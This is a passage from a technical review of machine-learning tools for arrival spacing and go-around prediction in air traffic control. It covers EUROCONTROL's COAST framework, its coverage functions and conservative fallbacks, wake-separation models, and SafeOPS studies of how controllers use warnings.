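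A time-to-fly model outputs one number, which can't be checked for internal consistency, so it has to be compared with a second estimate. In the earlier example of an aircraft 5 nautical miles out, flying at a constant airspeed of 140 knots into a 45-knot headwind, dividing distance by ground speed gives 189 seconds. If the two estimates normally agree to within 15 seconds, a check that rejects larger differences would reject the tree ensemble's 157 seconds and the 142 seconds of a model that had drifted to its training average. It would accept the neural network's 184 seconds, which is nearly right. The check makes all three decisions correctly without needing examples of strong winds.

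Researchers already use physical checks on generated trajectories, mainly for simulation. *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach* (2025) uses recorded flights to set bounds on drag and airspeed, because its learned distributions have no limits and can produce implausible descents. These bounds also depend on how much data is available. The study had 41,011 descents for the Boeing 737-800 but only 257 for a small turboprop, so an unusual but real turboprop descent could fall outside the bounds.

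*Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (2025) converts each generated path into waypoints, has a flight simulator fly them, and measures how far the simulated path departs from the generated one. This gives a graded result instead of a pass or fail. The comparison could also run during operations if the simulator were fast enough.

These checks can't catch errors smaller than their tolerance. Hodgkin and colleagues compared 50 real climbs with a standard physics model's prediction that a Boeing 737-800 takes 499 seconds to climb to 30,000 feet. The real times had a standard deviation of 56 seconds, so a check that allowed two standard deviations either way would accept any time within about 111 seconds of the physics model's prediction. The tolerance could be much tighter on the final approach, where the path is fixed and speeds vary less.

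Many serious errors would pass even a tight check. A predicted left turn is flyable even if the aircraft turns right, and so is a predicted path that misses a controller's decision to send the aircraft on a longer route. The physics estimate can also share the model's mistake, like the runway corners that all shift together. In the earlier example, an aircraft has a tailwind at the start of the last four miles and a headwind for the rest, and it needs 120 seconds to fly them. A calculation from its ground speed at the start gives 93 seconds. A learned model that also treats the tailwind as constant gives almost the same answer, so the check accepts a prediction that is about 27 seconds too short.

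## Falling back to a conservative rule

A system should reject a prediction when the expected cost of using it exceeds the cost of the fallback, the simpler and more cautious rule that takes its place. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction is dangerously wrong, *q* the chance that the fallback is, *C* the cost of such an error, and *F* the extra cost of using the fallback. The system should reject the prediction if

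*pC* > *qC* + *F*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *F*/*C*

For landing aircraft, the usual fallback is wider spacing, and *F* is the delay it causes. An average gap of 90 seconds allows 40 landings an hour and a gap of 100 seconds allows 36, according to Cappellazzo's EUROCONTROL presentation *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*. If the fallback adds 10 seconds to one gap while 20 aircraft are queuing, the total delay is 200 seconds. Suppose a gap that is too small causes 3,000 seconds of delay (*C*), because the follower has to go around and take a later landing slot. *F*/*C* is then about 7%. In a quiet hour, the fallback delays one aircraft by 10 seconds and a go-around causes perhaps 900 seconds of delay, so the ratio is about 1%. If the prediction has a 4% chance of being wrong and the fallback has almost none, the prediction is worth using in the rush hour but not in the quiet hour.

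Safety matters as well as delay, because an aircraft that follows too closely may fly into its leader's wake, a pair of rotating air currents that can roll it sharply. If the operator treats an error as 100 times worse than the delay, the rush-hour threshold falls from 7% to 0.07%. The decision then depends mostly on that ratio, which nobody can measure well.

EUROCONTROL's framework for using machine learning in air traffic control fixes a maximum error rate in advance instead of weighing costs for each flight. De Petris and colleagues let the air traffic control provider set the rate with the regulator's agreement, and suggest deriving it from how often aircraft currently get too close to each other. The system uses the learned model only where past data show that it meets this rate. The limit is the same at midnight and in the rush hour, so it doesn't give the best choice for each flight,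 but a regulator can check it.

### Time-to-fly models and buffers

The framework's main application is COAST, the Calibration of Optimised Arrival Spacing Tool. It uses an airport's past traffic and weather to train the models behind the spacing tool described earlier.

The tool shows two distances behind each aircraft. One is the separation the follower must have when the leader reaches the runway. The other applies earlier and is larger, because the gap shrinks when the leader slows down first. Suppose both aircraft are flying at 160 knots and the leader slows to 135 knots four miles from the runway. The leader takes 107 seconds to reach the runway, and the follower, still at 160 knots, gains about three quarters of a mile in that time.

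COAST predicts time-to-fly with an elastic net, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. It has a separate model for each of a series of distances from the runway threshold, such as 2 km. If a follower needs to be 90 seconds behind its leader and the models predict it will fly the last 3.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds, the basic separation is 3.5 nautical miles.

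The models predict average behaviour, so with this separation alone, about half of all followers would arrive too soon. COAST therefore adds a buffer. The developers replay recorded flights as if each follower had been exactly at the marked distance, and compare the resulting gap with the required one. They then train boosted trees to predict a chosen quantile of the shortfall. For a maximum error rate of 2%, this is the 98% quantile, the margin that would have been enough for 98 of every 100 similar pairs. If that margin is 6 seconds, the tool raises its target from 90 to 96 seconds and marks 3.7 miles.

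In the framework's general notation, *f*(*x*) is the prediction, *b*(*x*) the buffer and *y* the true value, and the aim is

*P*(*f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) < *y*) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the maximum error rate. This version is for quantities that are dangerous to underestimate, such as runway occupancy time. For a follower's time-to-fly the dangerous error is an overestimate, so the inequality is reversed.

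De Petris and colleagues keep the prediction and the buffer separate, rather than having one model predict the final distance, so that an engineer can see how much of the spacing comes from expected behaviour and how much from uncertainty.

Predictions from boosted trees stay nearly constant beyond the training data, so the buffer doesn't widen in unfamiliar wind. COAST therefore needs a separate test to decide whether to use the models.

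### Coverage functions, the conservative strategy and the selector

That test is the coverage function, which returns 1 if flights of a given kind have shown an acceptable error rate and 0 if they haven't. COAST has coverage functions for aircraft type, airline, runway, wake category and wind band, among others, and evaluates them on flights left out of the training data. Together they define an ODD based on measured errors, whereas the DLR method described earlier bases it on where the data are dense.

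Testing each kind of flight separately matters because the overall error rate can be low even when errors are common for a rare kind of flight.

The selector passes a flight if both its airline and its aircraft type pass. It passes a pair of flights if both flights pass, the runway passes, and the combination of the leader's wake category, the follower's wake category and the wind passes. If any of these fails, the tool uses the conservative strategy instead of the learned models.

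The conservative strategy estimates time-to-fly from the aircraft type's average airspeed in the current band of surface headwind and the expected headwind along the approach. If the type is too rare for an average, the strategy uses the worst case in the type's wake category. The buffer is a high quantile of the buffers in the training data for the same leader type, follower category and headwind band. Some types have enough flights for an average but too few to pass the coverage check. For these types, nearly all the caution comes from the buffer, because many flights are faster than average.

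### A common aircraft type and a new one

For example, two followers are both in the medium wake category and flown by the airport's main airline. One is an Airbus A320, and the other is a type that has never landed there. Each follows the same common leader to the main runway in light wind and must stay at least 90 seconds behind it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Airbus A320 | New type |
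|---|---|---|
| Time-to-fly models | 3.5 miles in 90 seconds | Return a time, but no flights of this type support it |
| Buffer model | 6 seconds | Returns a buffer with the same weakness |
| Coverage functions | All pass | Aircraft type fails |
| Selector | Uses the learned models | Uses the conservative strategy |
| Groundspeed assumed | 140 knots | 155 knots, the fastest in the category |
| Buffer applied | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
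| Distance marked | 3.7 nautical miles | 4.3 nautical miles |

The worst case for a follower is a fast aircraft, because it closes the gap sooner, while for a leader it would be an aircraft that slows down a lot. If the new aircraft actually flies at 140 knots, it lands 111 seconds after its leader, about 15 seconds later than the A320 would. With one such arrival an hour, the delay would have little effect on the airport.

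The assumption would be much more wasteful for a slow aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization's medium category includes both the A320 and the ATR 72, a turboprop. A turboprop with a groundspeed of 115 knots would take 135 seconds to cover the same 4.3 miles.

De Petris and colleagues write that the conservative approach "guarantees that safety is preserved". That claim is too strong for a new aircraft type, because the worst case comes from the types already in the data. In the example, the 4.3 miles are enough for a groundspeed of up to 172 knots, and a new type that flew faster would arrive too soon. A wake category groups aircraft mainly by weight and doesn't limit approach speed. The buffer also depends on the leader's type, and De Petris and colleagues don't explain which buffer applies behind a leader whose type isn't in the data.

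### How many flights it takes to show a 2% error rate

A type can fail the coverage test even if the model predicts it well, because there are too few flights to show it. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 2%. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent flights is 0.98ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, this chance must be at most 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

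The developer therefore needs 149 flights without an error. With one error, the number rises to 236, and with two, it rises to 313.

These are minimum numbers of flights, and a good model will often need more to pass. A model with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 149 flights. With 1,000 flights, the test allows 12 errors, and the same model would pass about 80% of the time.

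A strict version of this test would also conflict with how COAST sets its buffers. A buffer at the 98% quantile is meant to produce a 2% error rate, but a model whose true error rate is exactly 2% would pass the strict test at most 5% of the time, however many flights the developer collects. COAST requires only that the statistical bounds on the error rate be "close enough" to the target, and De Petris and colleagues do not define how close. A developer who wanted the stricter assurance could train the buffer to the 99% quantile and accept slightly wider spacing for common types.

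The 149 flights must also come from data set aside for the coverage test. The framework ideally divides the data into four independent parts: one to train the predictions, one to train the buffers, one for the coverage functions and conservative strategy, and one for final validation. COAST uses three parts and trains the predictions and buffers on the same flights. With three equal parts, a type needs about 447 recorded flights. At an airport with 200,000 arrivals a year, a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic would take more than two years to reach 447.

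Using the same flights for predictions and buffers can also make the buffers too small, because models usually fit their training flights better than new ones. De Petris and colleagues reply that the coverage functions would detect this on their separate data, though more flights would then go to the fallback.

Wind bands have even less data, because the selector tests them in combination with wake categories. If a pair of categories makes up 2% of traffic and a strong-wind band occurs 2% of the time, only one landing pair in 2,500 has both. Collecting 149 of them would take about 370,000 landing pairs. Pairs from the same windy afternoon also would not be independent.

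EUROCONTROL's *"ROCAT" Solution Optimised Runway Occupancy Time Spacing on final approach* (2023) describes a similar design for runway occupancy and a way to get more out of the data. Developers pair each flight with every other flight that landed within five minutes of it, treating the other flight as the leader. At 40 landings an hour, this gives each flight six or seven partners instead of one. This produces more varied pairs, including rare ones, while keeping the weather similar. But 149 artificial pairs made from 25 real flights are not 149 independent tests, and the method can't create a pair for an aircraft type that never landed.

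### When the fallback is cheap

De Petris and colleagues argue that the fallback has little effect on capacity because the pairs that need it are rare by definition. This argument is convincing for aircraft types. If 5% of pairs fall back and each gets 10 extra seconds, the average gap rises from 90 to 90.5 seconds and capacity falls from 40 landings an hour to 39.8.

The argument is weaker for wind. A wind band that occurs 1% of the time affects every pair while it lasts. If every pair gets 10 extra seconds throughout a windy afternoon, capacity falls to 36 an hour when strong wind may already have delayed traffic. Spacing by time should also help most in these conditions. The conservative strategy would keep some of that benefit, because it also accounts for the headwind when it converts time into distance. It loses only the finer prediction and the smaller buffer.

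The runway occupancy design turns a more accurate prediction into extra capacity without extra risk. Its basic rule multiplies the average occupancy time for a runway and aircraft type by 180 knots, a deliberately high speed that acts as a buffer, so 56 seconds becomes 2.8 nautical miles. With a learned prediction, developers lower that speed one knot at a time until the share of aircraft pairs that are too close matches that of the basic rule. At 175 knots, the same 56 seconds becomes 2.7 nautical miles. For rare aircraft types and runways, EUROCONTROL keeps the spacing that the airport already uses.

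### The wake-separation variant

Another application of the framework reduces the separation between arrivals when the leader's wake will be harmless sooner than usual. Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues developed it using laser measurements of wakes from about 24,000 flights at Paris Charles de Gaulle (*Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models*, 2022). They trained the models on 2016 data and tested them on 2017 data.

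One model predicts how long the wake will take to move out of the following aircraft's path, and another predicts how long it will take to weaken. The system uses the shorter of the two times. Both models learn quantiles directly, so their predictions already include the buffer. Their inputs include the wind and the behaviour of an earlier wake, all measured at least 15 minutes before landing so that controllers have time to act.

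The team defined a zone around the follower's path based on the aircraft's wingspan, the width of the wake and 35 metres of navigation error. At standard distances, 3% of pairs in the data had a wake inside this zone, so the team set the maximum error rate at 3%. This figure is not the rate of actual wake encounters, because controllers usually leave more than the minimum distance.

The fallback is simpler than COAST's. The system applies the standard distance if the models predict a longer time than that distance provides, or if a test called the support model rejects the case. It can therefore reduce separation but never increase it beyond current practice, even when a prediction is overcautious. The standard distance also has a track record in daily operations, whereas COAST's conservative strategy is a new calculation that needs validation.

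De Petris and colleagues describe the support model as a check on whether the training data contained enough flights in similar wind. Frigerio and colleagues describe the same purpose, but the model, a random forest, predicts only whether a wake will have a travel time to a given distance from the runway centreline. Some recorded wakes have no such time, because the wind was too light to carry them that far or the measurement failed. If the model predicts that there will be no travel time, the standard distance applies.

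This works for light winds, but it doesn't measure how unfamiliar a wind is. Like any random forest, the support model would treat an unusually strong crosswind like the strongest in its training data. Those winds usually carried the wake away, so the model would probably accept the case. A limit on crosswind, or a count of similar training flights, would test familiarity more directly.

In the 2017 test, the system could reduce separation for more than half of the flights, by an average of 9 seconds. The average reduction ranged from 3 seconds in mild crosswinds to 37 seconds in strong ones. The wake-movement model's error rate stayed below 3% in every crosswind band tested, and the wake-strength model met its targets. The team did not test the models at another airport.

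Frigerio and colleagues report each model's errors separately, but not the error of the shorter of the two times, which is the one the system uses. When either model predicts a dangerously short time, the system is likely to use it, so the combined error rate could be higher than either model's own.

### Combinations that the coverage functions miss

COAST tests airline and aircraft type separately, and this works only if their effects on the error are independent. De Petris and colleagues call that assumption "usually not realistic". In their example, an airline flies two aircraft types, and the model predicts the common one well and the rare one badly. The rare type can make the whole airline fail the test, and the airline's common aircraft then get wider spacing than they need.

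The opposite mistake, accepting flights that should be rejected, is more dangerous. Suppose an airline has 1,000 flights in the coverage data, 20 of them by one aircraft type. Four of those 20 have errors, as do eight of the other 980. With 12 errors in 1,000 flights, the airline passes even the strict test. If the type also has 12 errors in 1,000 flights across all airlines, it passes too. The selector then accepts the airline's flights of this type, although one in five had an error.

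De Petris and colleagues propose testing airline and aircraft type together, but acknowledge that this divides the data into smaller groups. With 50 types and 30 airlines there are 1,500 combinations, and most would have far fewer than 149 flights. Combining every feature would send much of the traffic to the fallback. The framework therefore relies on developers' expert judgement to choose which combinations to test. COAST already tests leader category, follower category and wind together, but not airline and type.

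The final validation provides some protection. It measures errors on fresh data, both overall and for different pair types and wind conditions, to find groups with systematic errors. It would reveal the errors for the airline in the example only if someone looked at that airline's flights of that type.

The developers also run COAST on artificial inputs, including values at the edge of the ODD and values absent from the training data. They compare the resulting distances with those from a simpler model based on aircraft type and wind. COAST's spacing should be tighter in common cases and wider in rare ones. They also check that small changes to the training data don't change the results much. These tests can reveal an implausible distance or a selector that fails to fall back, but they can't measure an error rate because no aircraft flew the artificial cases.

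### Changes after the models enter service

The framework has no live monitoring. Once a coverage function accepts an aircraft type, that type stays accepted until somebody repeats the test. If an airline then tells its crews to start slowing down later in the approach, its aircraft will reach the runway sooner than predicted. The airline, type, runway and wind will all still match the training data, so the selector will continue to use the learned models.

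De Petris and colleagues reply that they deliberately limited the framework to training, validating and choosing between models, and left out deployment. This is a reasonable division of work, but it means the error rate in the safety case applies to past traffic, not to the traffic that controllers are handling.

The monitor of recent errors described earlier would suit a spacing tool, because the true time-to-fly is known within minutes. If the error rate for a common aircraft type rose from 2% to 10%, the next 100 landings of that type would include about ten errors instead of two. At 40 landings an hour, those 100 landings would take about two and a half hours if nearly all the traffic were that type. For a type that lands once a day, they would take more than three months, so monitoring is slowest for the types that already had little data.

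The later runway occupancy document goes further by requiring airports to monitor occupancy times in operation and update the spacing regularly, especially after a change in the fleet or the runway's layout. If a change is clearly safe, the airport can keep using the old spacing until it has new measurements. For example, a new high-speed exit should not make aircraft stay on the runway longer.

### COAST's results and current status

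The published validation of COAST mostly describes a method. De Petris and colleagues don't report measured error rates or the share of pairs that passed the coverage functions, and they don't compare capacity with and without the fallback. Their one result, the capacity gain of up to 5% in light wind mentioned earlier, is for COAST and the spacing tool together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from machine learning. SESAR JU's *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, which describes the concept behind COAST, predicts reduced spacing for most pairs of aircraft but lists a safety benefit only as "potential".

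EUROCONTROL offers COAST as a service that builds models for each airport from that airport's flight and weather data. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, lists retraining at each airport as a remaining constraint. An airport that adopts COAST must therefore collect data on enough local flights to pass the coverage tests again.

No airport seems to have been publicly named as using COAST's models in live traffic. Cappellazzo lists Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam Schiphol as using time-based separation, but presents COAST separately and names no airport using it. The tool at Heathrow and Schiphol is Intelligent Approach, which SESAR JU attributes to the UK air traffic control company NATS and the technology company Leidos. Cappellazzo also lists plans or interest at Vienna, Copenhagen, Dublin, Stockholm, Zagreb, Barcelona, Istanbul, Paris Charles de Gaulle and Zurich.

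Adoption can take years. Vienna's air traffic control provider released a spacing tool in 2024, but controllers use only the function that displays fixed distances. EUROCONTROL's *LSSIP Year 2025 for Austria* (2026) reports 0% progress on time-based separation at the end of 2025. The provider's plan, which doesn't mention COAST, is to introduce time-based separation with a new air traffic control system in September 2028, nearly five years after the European target date of December 2023.

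## Giving controllers and pilots uncertain predictions

A spacing tool can widen spacing automatically, but no automatic rule exists for a predicted go-around, so a person has to decide what to do with each warning. The EU-funded project SafeOPS studied this decision with tower controllers, who clear aircraft to land and take off.

Go-arounds are hardest to handle when landings and take-offs share a runway. An aircraft that abandons its landing is already flying fast, while the one that has just taken off ahead of it is still accelerating, so the gap between them can shrink quickly. At some airports, both aircraft then turn the same way. Pilots also fly and navigate before they radio the controller, so their call can come several tens of seconds after the go-around begins, according to SafeOPS's *Integrated Risk Framework*.

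### What a controller can still change

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, by Beller, Özer and colleagues, describes a busy runway at Munich. Arrivals are 5 nautical miles apart, and one aircraft takes off in each gap. Each arrival flies at 135 knots, and any go-around begins 0.9 miles from the runway threshold. In calm air, this gives the controller the following times.

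| Distance of the arrival when the warning appears | Time until the go-around | Departing aircraft | What the controller can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 136 seconds | Waiting beside the runway | Keep it off the runway |
| 4 nautical miles | 83 seconds | Lined up on the runway | Withhold the take-off clearance, but then send the arrival around |
| 2 nautical miles | 29 seconds | Already cleared for take-off | Prepare instructions for both crews |

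In this scenario, the controller clears the departure for take-off when the arrival is 2.7 miles out. A warning at 4 miles comes about 35 seconds before that clearance, and one at 2 miles about 19 seconds after it. In *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022), controllers said that 4 miles is the last point at which a prediction can change their plan, and that later warnings only make them more alert.

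Early warnings are also the hardest to get right. About 98% of the go-arounds at Munich and Frankfurt began within the last 2 miles of the approach, so at 4 or 6 miles out the model has to predict a go-around that usually hasn't begun.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

In *Predicting Airplane Go-Arounds Using Machine Learning and Open-Source Data*, Figuet, Monstein and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict go-arounds on runway 14 at Zürich. The model makes its prediction when the aircraft is 10 km (5.4 nautical miles) from the runway. Its inputs include the last 50 seconds of the aircraft's track, the time gap to the aircraft ahead and the weather. On 242,959 approaches, it correctly predicted half of the go-arounds and wrongly predicted a go-around for just under 7% of landings.

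Those figures sound respectable, but only about 3 in 1,000 approaches end in a go-around. Out of 1,000 approaches, the model catches 1.5 of the 3 go-arounds and gives false warnings for about 70 of the 997 landings. Only 1.5 of its 71.5 warnings, or 2%, are right. In general,

precision = *rg* / [*rg* + *f*(1 − *g*)]

where precision is the share of warnings that are right, *r* is the recall (the share of go-arounds that the model catches), *g* is the go-around rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. At 40 landings an hour, a controller would get nearly three false warnings an hour and a correct one about every 17 hours.

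To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.017%, or one landing in 6,000.

The problem is easy to miss during development. Figuet and colleagues drew their training and test examples from a mix of 695 go-arounds and only 1,000 landings. On that mix, 83% of the warnings would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. The recall may also be slightly overstated, because the 242,959 approaches include the training flights, which contain about half of the go-arounds.

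### The SafeOPS models

SafeOPS chose to give few warnings, most of them correct. Controllers in its workshops wanted to avoid nuisance alerts. They worried less about go-arounds the system failed to predict, which leave them no worse off than they are today.

The team used ADS-B data and airport weather reports from April 2018 to February 2020. After refining its data processing, it had 227,044 approaches with 646 go-arounds at Munich, and 377,712 with 1,237 at Frankfurt. The inputs included each aircraft's speed, height, descent rate and sideways deviation at half-mile intervals, along with wind, visibility and recent runway traffic. The team built a separate model for each airport and prediction distance.

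Hernández and colleagues compared several kinds of model at 4 miles and chose LightGBM, a fast boosted-tree method. To make up for the shortage of go-arounds, they generated artificial ones by interpolating between real ones, until there were about 5% as many go-arounds as landings. They also tried removing landings from the training data and penalising some errors more heavily. The models then caught more go-arounds, but precision fell drastically, so the team dropped both methods.

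At Munich, the refined models predicted 34% of go-arounds at 2 miles, 21% at 4 miles and 8% at 6 miles, with a precision of about 90% at all three distances. An earlier version had predicted 54% at 2 miles. The refined data contained more approaches than the earlier data but 127 fewer go-arounds. The share predicted at 2 miles may have fallen because some of the earlier go-arounds were labelling errors that were easy to predict.

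The precision figures are based on few warnings. The published percentages match a test set with 129 go-arounds, in which the Munich models gave 50 warnings at 2 miles (44 of them right), 31 at 4 miles (27 right) and 11 at 6 miles (10 right). At 6 miles, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 59% to nearly 100%.

### A model that warns more often

Ding and colleagues made the opposite choice for their JFK model, setting its warning thresholds with a score that treats recall as twice as important as precision. The table gives the share of go-arounds caught (recall), then the share of warnings that were right (precision).

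| Distance from the runway | SafeOPS, Munich | SafeOPS, Frankfurt | JFK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 8%, 91% | 21%, 78% | 89%, 59% |
| 4 nautical miles | 21%, 87% | 25%, 91% | 92%, 54% |
| 2 nautical miles | 34%, 88% | 40%, 89% | 92%, 41% |

The JFK model has more information about the runway than SafeOPS, which had little data on ground movements. The JFK model's inputs include the number of objects on the runway, how long the aircraft ahead spent there after landing, and the predicted time margin between one aircraft leaving the runway and the next arriving.

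SafeOPS's display marks an aircraft only if a go-around is very likely, while the JFK demonstration shows a probability for each arrival, updates it every five seconds and lists the factors that contribute most. The JFK demonstration must also work out which runway each aircraft is heading for, and it does so correctly for about 90% of flights at 10 miles and nearly all within 8 miles.

The higher recall at JFK does not necessarily mean that the model is better, because the two teams were predicting quite different sets of events. Of the 231 go-arounds in the JFK test data, 130 (56%) began more than 2 miles from the runway, compared with about 2% at Munich and Frankfurt, perhaps because the teams detected go-arounds differently. Hernández and colleagues also cite a Philadelphia model that predicted 56% of go-arounds at 2 miles with 90% precision, which fell to 66% at 6 miles.

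### A simulation with five tower controllers

In 2022, SafeOPS ran workshops with five tower controllers to test how they would use the warnings. Each controller watched a simulated radar screen on a laptop and gave instructions to an operator, who steered the aircraft. An arriving aircraft turned red on the screen when the system predicted a go-around.

The scenario was the busy Munich runway described above, in cloud or poor visibility, with a departure route that conflicts with the go-around route. The researchers compared correct and false warnings at each distance with the same situations without a warning. They measured workload by counting the controller's instructions and coordination calls. For safety, they checked whether the two aircraft stayed at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres vertically. For capacity, they checked whether the arrival landed and whether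 the departure took off in its planned gap.

| Case | Separation kept | Arrival landed | Departure used its gap | Controller's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around, no warning | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Go-around, warning at 6 miles | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Go-around, warning at 4 miles | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Go-around, warning at 2 miles | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| Landing, no warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
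| Landing, false warning at 6 miles | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Landing, false warning at 4 miles | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Landing, false warning at 2 miles | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Without a warning, the two aircraft came within 1.9 miles of each other at nearly the same height. The controller had to turn the arrival away, keep the departure straight and coordinate both changes with a colleague. With a correct warning at 4 or 6 miles, the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles horizontally, and the controller took one action after the go-around began instead of three.

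A false warning at 6 miles led to the loss of a take-off slot. A false warning at 4 miles was more disruptive because the controller kept the departing aircraft waiting on the runway and had to send away an arriving aircraft that would have landed. A warning at 2 miles made no practical difference in either case.

In *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) also ran the scenario with a heavy aircraft departing ahead of a medium one. Without a warning, the arrival climbed across the heavy aircraft's path 221 metres above it. With a correct warning at 4 or 6 miles, the two paths never came close.

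The results show what is possible in a situation chosen because the warnings were expected to help. The researchers programmed the predictions in advance, and the controllers knew beforehand whether a go-around would happen. All five controllers agreed on the same tactics, so the study provides little evidence of how responses might vary. The controllers said the weather conditions in the study occur at Munich only 20% to 25% of the time. In better visibility, they would separate the aircraft by sight and use a warning only to stay alert.

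The finding that false warnings do not reduce safety is also limited, because the safety measures cover only the distance between two aircraft. In an unnecessary go-around, the crew must still fly a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground and then a second approach.

### What a warning must be worth

With the Munich model, the controllers' tactic at 4 miles results in four unnecessary go-arounds for every 27 correct warnings, or about 0.15 per correct warning. If controllers responded to the JFK model in the same way, there would be about 0.84 per correct warning, and at the Zürich classifier's precision there would be more than 40.

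A warning is worth acting on if avoiding one conflict justifies the number of unnecessary go-arounds that come with it. The Munich model may well meet this standard in busy traffic and poor visibility, but the Zürich classifier clearly doesn't. SafeOPS didn't estimate how bad a conflict or an unnecessary go-around is, so it couldn't set a minimum precision.

The same tactic makes errors hard to measure once a tool is in use. After a warning at 4 miles, the controller sends the aircraft around, and nobody can tell whether it would have landed, so every warning appears correct. If developers retrain the model on these flights, they will reinforce its false warnings. A monitor that tracks recent errors would also miss them. The tactic at 6 miles avoids this problem because the aircraft continues its approach and the outcome can be observed.

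### What the absence of a warning means

Most arrivals on the SafeOPS display have no go-around label, and the display doesn't show the controller why. The model may have estimated a very low probability of a go-around, or the estimate could be 60%, which is still too low to trigger a warning. The flight could also be so unlike the training data that the estimate means little.

At Munich, 2.85 in 1,000 approaches end in a go-around. Among approaches with no warning at 4 miles, about 2.3 in 1,000 still do. The absence of a warning is therefore very weak evidence that an aircraft will land, so Beller and colleagues write that controllers must not use it when deciding whether to clear another aircraft onto the runway or for take-off.

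Go-arounds from runway 14 at Zürich can conflict with departures from runway 16, and the rules that keep them apart limit the airport's capacity. Figuet and colleagues suggested that a low predicted probability of a go-around in the next hour might help justify smaller gaps, provided that other risks, such as wake encounters, allowed it. Their hourly model wasn't good enough for this, as its median predicted probability was 5.6% for hours with a go-around and 4.5% for hours without one.

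The higher a model's recall, the more tempting it is to rely on the absence of a warning. In the JFK test, only about 1 in 4,000 flights without a warning at 4 miles later went around, so a controller could reasonably begin to treat the absence of a warning as confirmation that a flight will land. But that figure applies only to flights like those in the test, and the display would look the same for an approach to a rarely used runway or in a wind outside the training data.

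The week of the year, the Munich model's most important input at 4 miles, shows how this could happen. The data cover less than two years, so each week appears at most twice, and the random split put flights from the same weeks in both the training and test data. The model may have learned which particular weeks had many go-arounds, perhaps because of storms. In a later year, a range check on the inputs would accept the same week number, even though it contains no information about that year's weather.

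A display could separate these cases by adding a third state, "no prediction", for flights that a runtime monitor rejects. The monitor would reject a flight because its inputs are unfamiliar or recent prediction errors are large, but not because go-arounds are rare.

### How people might respond

SafeOPS didn't test a low-confidence flag. Its evidence on trust comes mainly from interviews and from ratings by two controllers, who had not used a working tool. Observing people over months of routine work would provide much stronger evidence.

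Some evidence of ignored warnings comes from pilots, who seldom follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach. The industry figures given earlier imply that they do so about 3% of the time, and Hernández and colleagues cite 5% to 10%. Crews may believe they can still correct the approach. A learned warning that is wrong about half the time would give them less reason to go around than the existing rule does.

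A low-confidence flag would be even easier to ignore, because most flagged flights would land normally. If go-arounds were ten times as common among flagged flights as among others, about 97% of flagged flights would still land without one.

A controller could over-trust the predictions by treating a go-around warning as certain and letting a vehicle cross the runway, or by treating the absence of a warning as certain and making no backup plan. Five controllers told SafeOPS that they would always prepare for an unexpected go-around. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (significantly), one of them rated the chance of being misled at 1 and another at 2. Their training supports this view because it teaches them never to base control on an assumption. But people do not always predict well how they will behave after a tool has been right for a year, and Beller and colleagues call for long-term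 studies of misuse and loss of skill.

The interviews also suggest when controllers might trust a prediction too much. SafeOPS describes a day when many crews report strong winds and the tool gives wind as its main reason for predicting a go-around. Controllers would tend to trust that prediction more. But if the wind is stronger than any in the training data, the explanation seems most convincing when the model has the least evidence for its estimate.

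Controllers said that their trust would depend mainly on their own experience of the tool's accuracy, but they would get little of that experience. At the rates measured at Munich, the 4-mile model would give about one warning every four days for the whole airport. A controller who handled a twentieth of the arrivals would see about four warnings a year and a false one roughly every two years, so it could take them a long time to notice that the model had become less accurate.

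A low-confidence flag can also come too late. Suppose a flight has no warning at 6 or 4 miles, and the monitor rejects its inputs at 2 miles. By then the departing aircraft already has its take-off clearance, and it is too late for the controller to change the plan. The flag has to appear by about 4 miles to be of much use. A warning also has to be withdrawn by about that point, because by 2 miles the controller may already have sent the arriving aircraft around.

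### The case against another flag

In a busy tower, a low-confidence flag could easily do more harm than good. The controllers SafeOPS interviewed wanted short messages that would not clutter the radar screen. They preferred almost certain warnings to probabilities they would have to interpret under time pressure. One also thought monitoring the predictions could leave slightly less time for other tasks.

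Controllers could also see far more low-confidence flags than go-around warnings. If a monitor rejects 1% of ordinary flights, it flags one arrival every two and a half hours at 40 landings an hour. The Munich model at 4 miles gives a go-around warning for about one arrival in 1,500, or one every 37 hours at the same landing rate, so there would be about 15 flags for each warning.

A stronger objection is that the flag may not change what anyone does. If controllers follow SafeOPS's guidance, they prepare for a go-around whether the display shows "no prediction" or nothing. The flag then takes their attention without improving their decisions. It is useful only if controllers rely on the absence of a warning, either because the procedure allows smaller gaps or because relying on it has gradually become a habit.

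This is a reason not to mark individual aircraft, but a weaker reason not to show the tool's status. Strong winds, a runway change or a lost data feed usually affect every arrival for a while. A single message that predictions are unavailable for that runway would cover them all, and a supervisor could announce it before the next aircraft reached 6 miles. The message would not help with one unusual flight on an otherwise normal day. For that flight, the safest way to use the current models is the one SafeOPS recommends, in which a warning can make the controller more cautious but the lack of a warning never justifies a smaller margin.

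## Flight tests, operational use and regulation

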